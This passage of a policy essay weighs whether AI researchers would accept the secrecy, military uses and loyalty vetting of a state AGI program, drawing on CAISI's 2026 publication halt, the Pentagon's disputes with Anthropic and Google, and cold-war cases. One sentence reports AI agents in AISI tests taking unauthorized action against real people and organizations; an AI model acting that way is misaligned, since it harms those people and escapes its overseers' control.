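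In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" ones about generative AI. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A former researcher said that being unable to publish was a career killer, and the newspaper linked the new rules to some departures.

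Seven people, some of whom had already left, are a small and probably unhappy sample. And when Jumper and Shazeer left, they chose Anthropic and OpenAI, which don't publish how they train their best models either. If secrecy were researchers' main objection, more leading researchers would presumably be moving to universities.

### What a state ban would add

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the compute used to train it, citing competition and safety. The labs still publish a good deal of safety research, but they mostly keep secret how they build frontier models. Researchers who do that work have already given up publishing it, so in the earlier salary illustration they lost nothing extra by moving to a secret state program.

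Classification restricts more than publishing papers, and it binds researchers more tightly than company secrecy does. A company protects its secrets mainly through contracts and lawsuits, although stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime. A researcher who quits a company can't take documents or reveal specific secrets, but keeps the general skill of training models, and information is no longer a trade secret once another lab publishes it. Disclosing classified information can bring up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act. Information stays classified even after a newspaper prints it, until the government decides otherwise, and some people must submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives.

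The rules also limit what researchers can say in private. An engineer at a lab who complains over dinner that this week's training run failed may be breaking a contract, but is unlikely to be prosecuted. In a classified program, the same complaint could end a career. A researcher's spouse might know only the employer's name, and the researcher could no longer ask an old friend at another lab for help with a problem.

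| What publication provides | At a secretive frontier lab | In a classified program |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Core methods stay private, but people in the field often know who did what, and the public can use the model. | Only cleared colleagues know, and not all of them. |
| Proof of skill | Other labs can judge by reputation and interview. | The candidate may be unable to describe the work. |
| Correction | Hundreds of colleagues can check a result, and users find faults in the product. | Only people with access to that compartment can check it. |
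| Adding to public knowledge | Safety papers and products carry some of it outside. | It waits for declassification. |

For lab researchers, the publication ban itself would probably be a minor deterrent. The larger one is that they would still be bound by secrecy after changing jobs. Academics would face both, although Sauermann and Roach's survey suggests that a fair number of young scientists don't care much about publishing.

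### The halt at CAISI

The US government has recently restricted publishing by its own AI researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order under which companies could voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

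Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarizes the Journal's story, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Unnamed sources said the officials gave it on security grounds, because people might misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. CAISI was to continue testing models and working with other agencies.

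The June order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science office. He supported the security work but argued that open findings help other researchers and testers. CAISI had also used its reports to show the public how Chinese models compared with American ones and to warn businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models. Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

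The halt was partial. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, overstates it by saying that the center, CAISI, has stopped publishing its research. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model, only five weeks after the reported order. A joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model followed six days later, and then an assessment of GLM-5.3. In late November the center was still asking for public comment on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

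But since June, NIST has listed no evaluation devoted to an American model. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the Chinese model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The most capable American models, which the report does not name, averaged 28.5. Evaluations devoted to American models were already rare, and the last ones on NIST's list date from before June 2025, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. The order may therefore have stopped fewer reports than the headlines implied, though outsiders can't know what CAISI had ready to publish.

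Some material on Chinese models has apparently disappeared as well. In August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to the commerce secretary that CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship (Khanna 2026). Under the administration's own AI plan, CAISI was supposed to study both and publish as appropriate. Fear of hackers and bioweapons doesn't obviously explain the omission.

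The rules for testing AI models have also become secret. The White House finalized its voluntary framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them.

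It is hard to say whether CAISI has lost staff because of any of this. The Associated Press mentions departures, but CAISI's repeated changes of director and its budget, about an eighth of AISI's, could also explain them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. Transformer also reports that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none from CAISI. A researcher at AISI can point to those findings in a job interview. AISI has even published a report on an incident in which AI agents in its own tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

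CAISI's staff had joined an organization that published its work, and officials changed that within days of an executive order. If a state AGI program promised researchers the freedom to publish, they would have reason to ask who could withdraw that freedom.

### Compartments and remote sites

Secrecy between colleagues can slow work more than secrecy toward the outside world. In a 1975 talk, Feynman described technicians at Los Alamos who did calculations for the bomb on IBM machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They had solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they worked nights, invented better methods and finished nine problems in three months. Some of that ninefold improvement must have come from practice and from Feynman himself, who had just taken over the group, but he gave most of the credit to the technicians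 knowing what they were doing.

Feynman also recalled that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing material in ways that could have set off a chain reaction, because nobody had told them about the danger. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed the problem, and the army had to let Feynman explain some of the physics. An AI program could have a similar problem if the people training a model weren't cleared to read what its testers had found.

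Compartmentalization also keeps people from judging whether they want to do the work. The technicians could hardly have objected to the bomb before they knew about it. Groves considered this a strength of the system. He wanted each person to know only what the job required, partly so that scientists would focus on their own tasks instead of following their curiosity.

At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer held regular meetings where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem, and Groves was more willing to tolerate them because the site was fenced and the mail was censored. A remote site can thus allow some openness inside, which researchers value highly, but they have to live there. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, the policy researcher Dean Ball doubts they would, saying that top engineers who are told to move to rural North Dakota will join a startup instead.

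Sella Nevo, who led a RAND report on securing AI models, says that even the strictest of the report's five security levels would not put everyone in a sealed building. Most lab work doesn't need direct access to the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Only small groups working directly on frontier models would face extreme isolation, which Nevo concedes most people would dislike. If that is right, a program could spare most of its staff the worst conditions, but the isolated few would probably include the people the labs most want to keep.

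### How much secrecy does the threat justify?

The first argument for secrecy is that it protects against theft. AI Frontiers describes foreign intelligence operations with a thousand or more people, who can hack a project, recruit its staff and tamper with its hardware at the same time. Guards and disconnected computers are sensible defenses against such operations. But they protect model weights, which journal articles don't contain, so the risk of theft supports a publication ban only where the secret is an idea.

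A training method worth stealing may fit on a page, and a researcher could reveal it in conversation without copying any files. If better algorithms explain most recent progress, as Kaplan believes, publishing them would help a rival short of chips more than almost anything else would.

China can also learn from American AI in ways that a publication ban wouldn't prevent. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The usual method is distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's answers and requires only access to a model on sale. Nevo knows of no reliable way to stop it once a model is online. A state program could avoid the problem by never releasing its models, but its researchers would then lose the satisfaction of seeing people use their work, which is much of what lab researchers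 get in place of publication.

The misuse argument against publishing is that a detailed report on a model's capabilities may tell criminals which model to use and how to get around its safeguards. Yet NIST has announced that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, allow it to help develop cyberattacks. This makes it difficult to argue that the public must never see similar findings about American models, which companies can monitor and repair. American models are more capable, so their weaknesses are more dangerous, which is a good reason to delay publication until the company has fixed them.

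### Remedies

Secret agencies have tried to give their scientists a private scientific literature. The NSA founded an internal technical journal in 1956. A classified journal can provide credit among colleagues and some correction, but it is little help to someone looking for a job outside. Ellis defended this closed way of working in an internal history in 1987. He argued that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it, so its practitioners need closed communities large enough to keep up the quality. Cocks has said that people in his line of work don't expect public recognition. But both men had chosen to stay at GCHQ, and people who found the secrecy unbearable would have left or never applied.

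The American weapons laboratories mix secret and open work. They spend a few percent of their budgets on research that their own scientists propose, much of which can be published, and they say this helps them recruit. Some young researchers start on open projects and move to weapons work later. The laboratories have an interest in protecting this funding, so their claim isn't conclusive, but the arrangement lets researchers maintain a publication record while they hold a clearance.

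An AGI program could publish its work on interpreting and testing models and keep its training methods secret. CAISI, now renamed, already works somewhat like this. According to its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it leads unclassified evaluations, while other agencies handle the classified process. The boundary would be awkward in practice, because a method for catching deceptive models might be harmless to publish while the example that proves it works comes from a secret model. If reviewers took a year over every such paper, researchers would soon stop writing them.

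Fixed release dates have the most encouraging precedent. In 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back papers on nuclear fission, and journals recorded when each paper arrived. Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan and two colleagues submitted their first report on plutonium in January 1941. *Physical Review* printed it in 1946 with the original submission date, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. They got full credit after a five-year delay, while Cocks waited 24 years and his method is named after other people.

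Few AI training methods are likely to stay valuable secrets for five years, so a program could release many papers sooner without giving much away. American law allows this in some cases. Under the 2009 executive order on classification, officials set a date or event for release when they classify something. The usual default is ten years, and the normal limit is 25. Information about nuclear weapon design falls under a separate law and has no automatic release date. If Congress put AI training methods under similar rules, the program could not promise its researchers a release date.

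## Would AI researchers accept military command and military uses?

A researcher who accepted secrecy would still want to know who gives the orders and what the finished model is for. Objections to military work come in three kinds. Some researchers would refuse to take orders from officers. Others don't mind who runs the laboratory, but don't want anyone to use their work in weapons or surveillance. A third group would accept many military uses if they had some say over which ones.

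Making the program civilian, as Chessen and Martell propose, would address researchers' objection to military command but not to military uses. A civilian laboratory can still give its model to the Pentagon, and its staff may never learn what the Pentagon does with it.

### The plan to put Los Alamos in uniform

General Groves originally planned Los Alamos as an army laboratory whose scientists would be commissioned officers. He expected military discipline to help keep the project secret. Oppenheimer had no objection and was ready to become a lieutenant colonel. But Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected when he tried to recruit them. They told him that scientists must be free to contradict their boss, which is hard when the boss is a colonel, and that a laboratory can't change direction quickly if every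 decision must go up a chain of command.

In February 1943 Oppenheimer warned James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the bomb project, that without civilian status the laboratory would lose the MIT physicists, and that people who had already agreed to come might reconsider. By the end of the month Groves and Conant had signed a compromise. The University of California would employ the scientists as civilians and Oppenheimer would direct the research, while an army officer commanded the site. The scientists would become officers when dangerous large-scale work began, but not before January 1944. Bacher accepted on the understanding that his acceptance letter would count as his resignation on the day the laboratory became military, which it never did.

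Rabi got the civilian laboratory he had asked for but still declined to join the staff, and visited as an adviser instead. He thought radar mattered more to the war, and he did not want three centuries of physics to culminate in a bomb. The compromise brought in Bacher, who objected to military command, but it did not address Rabi's dislike of the work's purpose.

It also didn't help people with less bargaining power. The army sent drafted technicians, including those who ran Feynman's IBM machines, to Los Alamos in uniform, and they lived in barracks under military discipline.

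In June 2025 the army returned to giving technologists ranks when it swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, among them OpenAI's chief product officer and its former chief research officer. Evidently some senior people in AI are willing to accept a military rank. But they serve part-time and could keep their civilian jobs, so this is weak evidence that anyone would accept military command full-time.

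### From Project Maven to "all lawful use"

In 2018, Google employees protested Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands signed a petition, about a dozen resigned, and Google let its contract lapse. Google then published principles that ruled out using AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Palantir and other contractors, which until recently included Anthropic, took over the work, according to Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

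In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. Anthropic therefore had no general objection to defense work, but it ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and the development of weapons that fire without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses.

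On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until Friday evening to agree. If he didn't, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt its model. The label would require other military contractors to certify that they weren't using Claude. The two threats seem hard to justify together, since the label implied that Claude was a danger and invoking the Act implied that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge later called the designation "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation".

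Before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. They argued that the Pentagon was dealing with the companies separately, hoping each would give in for fear that the other soon would, and asked the leaders of both to refuse the same two uses. More than 300 people at Google and 60 at OpenAI signed within about a day, some anonymously, and the total kept rising. That Friday OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said the agreement protected the same limits, but some analysts found wide loopholes. Altman later apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

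### What Google signed

Google took two months longer. In late February Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, organized a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to stop any deal that crossed those limits. About 250 people signed it, according to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Dean later signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner reports that senior managers spent March assuring him that Google would never agree to "all lawful use".

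In late April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes, as Bloomberg reported in *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). The employees went further than Turner by asking Google to reject all classified work. They reasoned that Google could not otherwise be sure of avoiding harmful uses. A company indeed can't easily see what happens on a classified network.

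Google signed anyway without telling its staff. Turner found out from a chat group at 11:45 p.m. The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. Transformer quotes a clause that the models "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons without proper human control. But Google has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out that "should not" creates no enforceable obligation. He also read the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that interferes with a lawful use.

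Google sometimes turns down weapons work. In February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although its official reason was a lack of resources. Turner replies that reviewers can recognize a drone swarm as a weapon, but that under a contract for all lawful uses, they will never hear about most uses.

### Four people who resigned

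Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned in March. In a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), she wrote that AI "has an important role in national security". She objected that OpenAI had announced its Pentagon deal before defining the limits. She wrote that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI answered that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

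René Mayrhofer, who joined Google in 2017 to lead Android platform security, was closer to rejecting military work in principle. In *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (Mayrhofer, 2026), he recalled signing the 2018 letter and argued that the current US government had repeatedly treated violations of international law as lawful. He also complained that management had decided without internal debate. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* quotes him as a pacifist who would not personally work for militaries "engaging in offensive warfare", though he considered strictly defensive action "somewhat different".

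Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she was already upset about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to Israel. The Pentagon deal made her decide to leave. She stopped working the day after it was announced, using sick leave and holiday, and formally resigned on October 20. In her resignation letter, quoted in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she also called racing to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". She therefore seems very unlikely to join any state AGI program, whether or not the military commanded it.

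Turner did the most to find terms he could accept. After federal agents shot two people dead in January, he began campaigning to stop Google from selling cloud services to immigration authorities. The campaign turned into a 25-page proposal for limits on military AI, which he wrote in his own time and showed to experts in military and surveillance law. Its two main rules were that a human would have to keep appropriate control over each use of force, and that nobody could use the AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people who weren't already under investigation. The rules allowed logistics, missile defense and many kinds of intelligence analysis.

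Google's chief scientist would appoint a review body of seven senior staff to enforce them, with two seats for the cloud division that sells to the military. Its advice would not be binding, though it could delay a contract by up to ten days. If Google overruled it, the company would have to disclose that in a yearly report to all AI employees. If a customer insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos supporting the uses the customer had in mind.

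Turner had lunch with Dean in March and suggested that he head the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On April 1 Turner messaged Hassabis directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him on to junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed within four weeks. Turner left on June 9 without another job and declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team.

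This is Turner's side of the story, and he warns readers that they can't verify his account of private conversations. He also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms. He wanted Google to offer them and then walk away.

All four objected partly to how their companies had made the decision. Only Mayrhofer and Liguori seem to have objected to most military uses. None of the four had to take orders from officers, so none complained about doing so.

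### Signatures and resignations

| Action | Date | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Google petition against Project Maven | 2018 | Thousands |
| DeepMind letter against military contracts | May 2024 | About 200 |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, at Google and OpenAI | February 2026 | More than 360 within about a day |
| Petition to Dean | February 2026 | About 250 |
| Letter to Pichai | April 2026 | More than 600 |
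| Named resignations over military contracts | March to October 2026 | 5 |

The fifth resignation was by Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who left in October. According to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese report of a BBC story, Kirsch considered Google's oversight too weak for military and classified work, and for building superintelligence safely. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the BBC found others who had left or were about to leave, but gave no total.

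The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts* reports that the 200 people who signed in 2024 were roughly 5 percent of DeepMind, which implies a staff of about 4,000. If DeepMind has not shrunk, its three named resignations amount to less than one employee in a thousand. A far larger share of researchers in the 2019 survey said they would resign, or threaten to, over lethal autonomous weapons, though Google has not announced that it will work on such weapons.

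Signing a letter takes a minute, hundreds of colleagues share the risk, and everyone keeps their salary and shares. Some signers risk more than others, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that more than 20 directors and vice presidents openly signed the letter to Pichai. Employees who resign, by contrast, lose their unvested stock, and many foreign employees also put their visas at risk.

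Many people who agreed with the letters did not sign them. Some staff had not heard of the deal or the letter, because Google never announced either. Others feared for their careers, Liguori told the BBC. Google had fired more than two dozen employees after protests over Nimbus in 2024. Google says it has safe channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

Former employees also have reasons to keep quiet. Liguori had signed a lifelong agreement not to disparage Google, and risked a lawsuit by speaking out. In November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticize it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). Anyone who left before then had good reason to give a neutral explanation, such as wanting a change. Some people change teams instead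 of leaving, and others never apply, so counts of departures miss them. A state program would have the same problem. A researcher who deletes a recruiter's email doesn't appear in any count, and the recruiter won't know whether the reason was the army, the pay or the commute.

Some researchers leave for reasons other than protest. Dean left Google in August to found a startup with three colleagues, and said the group wanted the fun and freedom of a startup. Turner is glad that Dean has, in effect, honored a 2018 pledge not to support autonomous weapons, but admits that no public evidence connects the departure to the Pentagon. Current and former DeepMind staff who spoke to Fortune (2026) blamed the lab's recent departures on rivals' offers of cash and stock, low morale, and frustration at Google's place in the AI race.

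### Why 2018 was different

Google dropped Maven after a protest but kept the 2026 contract after several protests, partly because employees are now easier to ignore. Laura Nolan, who resigned over Maven, says in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) that layoffs have weakened tech workers and that companies hope to replace some of their engineers with AI. She adds that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to organize.

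Refusing the Pentagon has also become riskier for a company. In 2018 Google lost one contract by refusing. By April 2026 its managers had seen what happened to Anthropic, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms. A refusal would have hurt Google badly without keeping AI off classified networks. Within days the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies.

Turner thought a mass walkout would not have worked. He guessed that Google could cope with losing a hundred ordinary engineers but not a few stars it could hardly replace, and that losing Dean alone might be enough. Dean never publicly threatened to leave, so the theory remains untested, but there is some evidence for it from the Pentagon. A defense official told Axios that the department was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". The New York Times reported in March that some officials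 hesitated to rely on Google, partly because of Maven and partly because some of its top researchers had signed the brief for Anthropic.

If Turner is right, researchers in a state AGI program could have more leverage than Google's employees do. A program with a few hundred staff would depend heavily on a handful of them, much as Oppenheimer depended on the physicists from MIT.

### Who should decide what is lawful?

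Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let a company dictate the terms on which the Pentagon makes operational decisions, or object to individual uses of its product. His position has a serious democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes jet engines doesn't approve each mission, and a commander can't plan around software whose maker might withdraw it during an operation. The Pentagon claimed that Anthropic had raised concerns about the use of Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied it, but the accusation shows that officials were worried about a company objecting to particular operations.

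The word "lawful" is the weak point. Congress wrote most surveillance law before anyone could feed a whole population's data to an AI model. Agencies can legally buy personal data from brokers, and a model could assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life. The executive branch also largely decides for itself what the law permits, sometimes in secret. The Pentagon insisted that its strikes on boats off Venezuela were legal, while independent experts described some of them as potential war crimes.

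These are good reasons to want better laws, but they don't show that companies should set their own limits until those laws pass. Turner partly agrees. His proposal let Google drop its own limits once Congress had legislated, and he concludes that society needs binding rules because it can't count on people like him.

Some leading researchers support defense work on its merits. Hassabis has said that AI companies need to work with governments because the world has become more dangerous and nobody can take the victory of democratic values for granted. His position has changed a lot since 2014, when Google bought DeepMind on terms that barred military use of its technology. A former co-director of Facebook's AI research lab is now chief scientist at Helsing, a German company that makes AI-enabled attack drones. *The implicated scientist* (Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia, 2026) mentions his career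 as an example of what it opposes. It argues that even basic research contributes to weapons when a military agency pays for it, and that researchers should refuse such funding where they can.

The Pentagon's argument would be stronger in a state program, because the researchers would work directly for the government. Public servants are supposed to carry out lawful policy or leave. A recruit would have even less say over how the work is used than a Google employee has.

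Congress could compensate for this by writing limits into the law creating the program. It could require human approval for each use of force, forbid bulk profiling of Americans, and give an independent inspector access to the records. Such a law would bind the government, unlike Google's contract. Turner and Kalinowski might accept that, since it resembles what they asked for, but Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia presumably would not.

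Another possible remedy is the right to abstain from projects that violate a researcher's personal moral standards. DeepMind's staff in Britain began a drive to unionize in May, a week after the Pentagon deal, and their demands include this right, according to The Verge Today. A state laboratory could grant it for work on a particular weapon, but hardly for work on the general model.

### Selling models compared with joining a program

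The people who signed and resigned in 2026 had mostly joined companies that promised not to do military work, or at least seemed unlikely to. Much of their anger was about a broken promise. Recruits to a state program would know from the start that the government might use the results for defense, so the people most likely to object would stay away and the rest would have less reason to feel betrayed. Nationality matters too. The Pentagon is a foreign military to Liguori, an Italian living in London, and an American citizen might feel differently about the same contract.

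The small number of resignations also does not show that most researchers would be willing to join. Someone who stays at Google after the Pentagon deal keeps the same job, pay and colleagues, and may never work on anything military. Tolerating that contract is a much smaller step than moving to a government laboratory. Recruits are also in a better position to bargain, and Rabi and Bacher got their way partly because they objected before joining.

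This evidence is most relevant to a program that took control of the existing labs. Hundreds of Google employees urged the company to refuse a contract, but the contract led to only a few known resignations in six months. A government therefore has reason to expect most of a lab's staff to stay through a gradual takeover, at least at first. It has less reason to expect this at Anthropic, where employees have watched their company fight the Pentagon in court over these limits, and some may have joined because of that fight.

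## What do loyalty investigations and political interference do to recruitment?

A researcher willing to accept the Pentagon as a customer might still not want the government to investigate their life and opinions. Officials could question their relatives abroad, ask what they think of the president, or remove them because of where they used to work.

Vetting for espionage is meant to establish whether someone might give secrets to a foreign power, willingly or under pressure, so debts and relatives in Shanghai are relevant but views on immigration are not. A test of political loyalty instead examines whether the person supports the government of the day or holds ideas it considers dangerous. Political interference mostly happens after hiring, when officials choose or remove staff for political reasons, or change what staff may find and report. An inquiry that begins as a hunt for spies easily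 turns into questions about what people believe.

### Why people who would pass stay away

Vetting can put off researchers who have nothing to hide. It takes months and is intrusive, and some people will not let an investigator interview their former partners for a job that pays much less than their current one.

Political tests are less predictable than ordinary security checks. An applicant can find out roughly how officials treat an old debt, but not how they will treat a donation to a candidate they oppose. A later official can also reopen the case of an applicant who passed.

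Some invented numbers show why reversal matters to someone who forfeits shares to join. Suppose the researcher plans to stay five years, and at the end of each year there is a one in five chance that officials push them out. The expected length of service is

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4 years

The shares are lost either way, so each year in the job would have to be worth nearly 50% more to justify giving them up.

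### The loyalty program of 1947

In March 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty investigations of all federal civilian employees and applicants. Boards could reject anyone they had "reasonable grounds" to believe was disloyal, and in 1951 Truman lowered the standard to reasonable doubt about the person's loyalty. Evidence could include "sympathetic association" with a group on the attorney general's list of subversive organizations. Employees got a hearing and could bring a lawyer, but often could not learn who had accused them. Dorothy Bailey, a government training officer, lost her job because of statements from informants whose names even the board didn't know. In 1951 the Supreme Court split evenly on her case, so her dismissal stood.

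The historian Robert Justin Goldstein estimates that 2,700 people were dismissed and 12,000 resigned between 1947 and 1956, out of more than five million screened. Many of those who resigned must have had other reasons, but some surely left to avoid a hearing they might have won. Neither figure includes people who never applied.

The physicist Edward Condon ran the National Bureau of Standards, which is now NIST, the parent of CAISI. In 1948 a subcommittee of the House Un-American Activities Committee called him one of the weakest links in American atomic security. The Commerce Department's loyalty board had already cleared him, and the Atomic Energy Commission soon did too, but the accusations continued. He left for the glassmaker Corning in 1951. In 1954 the navy restored his clearance, then suspended it again within months, and he gave up trying to keep it.

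Scientists told the government that this was hurting recruitment. Truman said in a September 1948 speech that eight prominent scientists had written to him, alarmed by their colleagues' worsening relations with the government. He blamed public smears, but not his own loyalty program. The psychologists Marie Jahoda and Stuart Cook interviewed dozens of federal employees for a 1952 article in the *Yale Law Journal*, and described people who had become careful about what they read, which groups they joined and whom they were seen with. This is all testimony, mostly from people who had stayed.

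The best survey from the period came too early to measure the effect of the loyalty program. The National Opinion Research Center interviewed scientists in universities, industry and government for *Science and Public Policy*, a 1947 report by a board led by John Steelman, an assistant to Truman. Universities were the favorite place to work, and government was generally unpopular, with complaints about salaries and red tape. Steelman's board finished its work in October 1947, before the loyalty boards had decided many cases. Because government was already unpopular with scientists, the loyalty program can't explain all the recruiting trouble that followed. Nobody seems to have repeated the survey a few years later, which might have separated the program's effect from that of the older complaints.

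### Oppenheimer and Qian

J. Robert Oppenheimer's case shows that a security clearance can offer little protection once the politics change. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared him in 1947, knowing about his left-wing friends and relatives. In December 1953 it suspended his clearance, citing largely the same associations, along with his opposition to building the hydrogen bomb. After a hearing in the spring of 1954, a three-man board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring the clearance. The commissioners also voted against restoring it, four to one, a day before his consulting contract was due to expire.

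Isidor Rabi testified that Oppenheimer's hearing was unnecessary because Oppenheimer was a consultant, and officials who didn't want his advice could have stopped asking for it. By holding the hearing, they showed other scientists that unwelcome technical advice could later count against them.

Several hundred scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest over the Oppenheimer case, but the weapons laboratories kept hiring, and there is no record of a mass departure. Hans Bethe, one of Oppenheimer's closest defenders, continued to advise the government. The case probably did more to make scientists cautious about giving advice than to make them leave the laboratories, although this is hard to show. Los Alamos was also one of very few places where anyone could do weapons physics, while an AI researcher can work at several companies.

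The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen had been in the United States since 1935. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on secret military projects during the war while still a Chinese citizen. In 1950 the government took away his security clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the late 1930s, which he denied. He could not do most of his work without it, and he decided to go to China.

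Officials then stopped Qian from leaving, held him for two weeks and began deportation proceedings. But they kept him in the country for five years because he knew too much, and let him go in 1955 during negotiations over American prisoners. He went on to lead China's missile program. Dan Kimball, undersecretary of the navy in 1950, later called Qian's treatment "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

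Iris Chang, in her 1995 biography *Thread of the Silkworm*, found no convincing evidence that Qian had been a party member. The officials who barred him were trying to keep knowledge from a rival but ended up delivering it. He might have gone home eventually anyway, and China would have built missiles without him, though probably more slowly.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to prosecute economic espionage. By the end of 2021 the department had also brought many cases against academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. *MIT Technology Review* compiled the public cases that December and found 77, with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter included charges of economic espionage. Prosecutors dropped the best-known case, against the MIT engineer Gang Chen,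 a year after his arrest.

Between December 2021 and March 2022, the Asian American Scholar Forum surveyed 1,304 Chinese American scientists who were faculty members at American universities. Yu Xie and colleagues published the results in *Caught in the Crossfire*, a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Want to contribute to American leadership in science and technology | 89% |
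| Do not feel safe as an academic researcher in the United States | 72% |
| Worry about collaborating with people in China | 65% |
| Have thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Avoid applying for federal grants (of those who had received one) | 45% |
| Are afraid to conduct research | 42% |

The respondents chose to take part, and the forum was campaigning against the initiative, so frightened scientists were probably more likely to answer. The true shares could be much lower. The survey also ran while the initiative was ending and several prosecutions were collapsing, when feelings were near their peak. Still, even if the true share of grant winners avoiding federal money were half what the survey found, it would be more than a fifth. Scientists may also be warier of a government job than of a grant, because a professor with a grant doesn't need a clearance or have a government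 boss.

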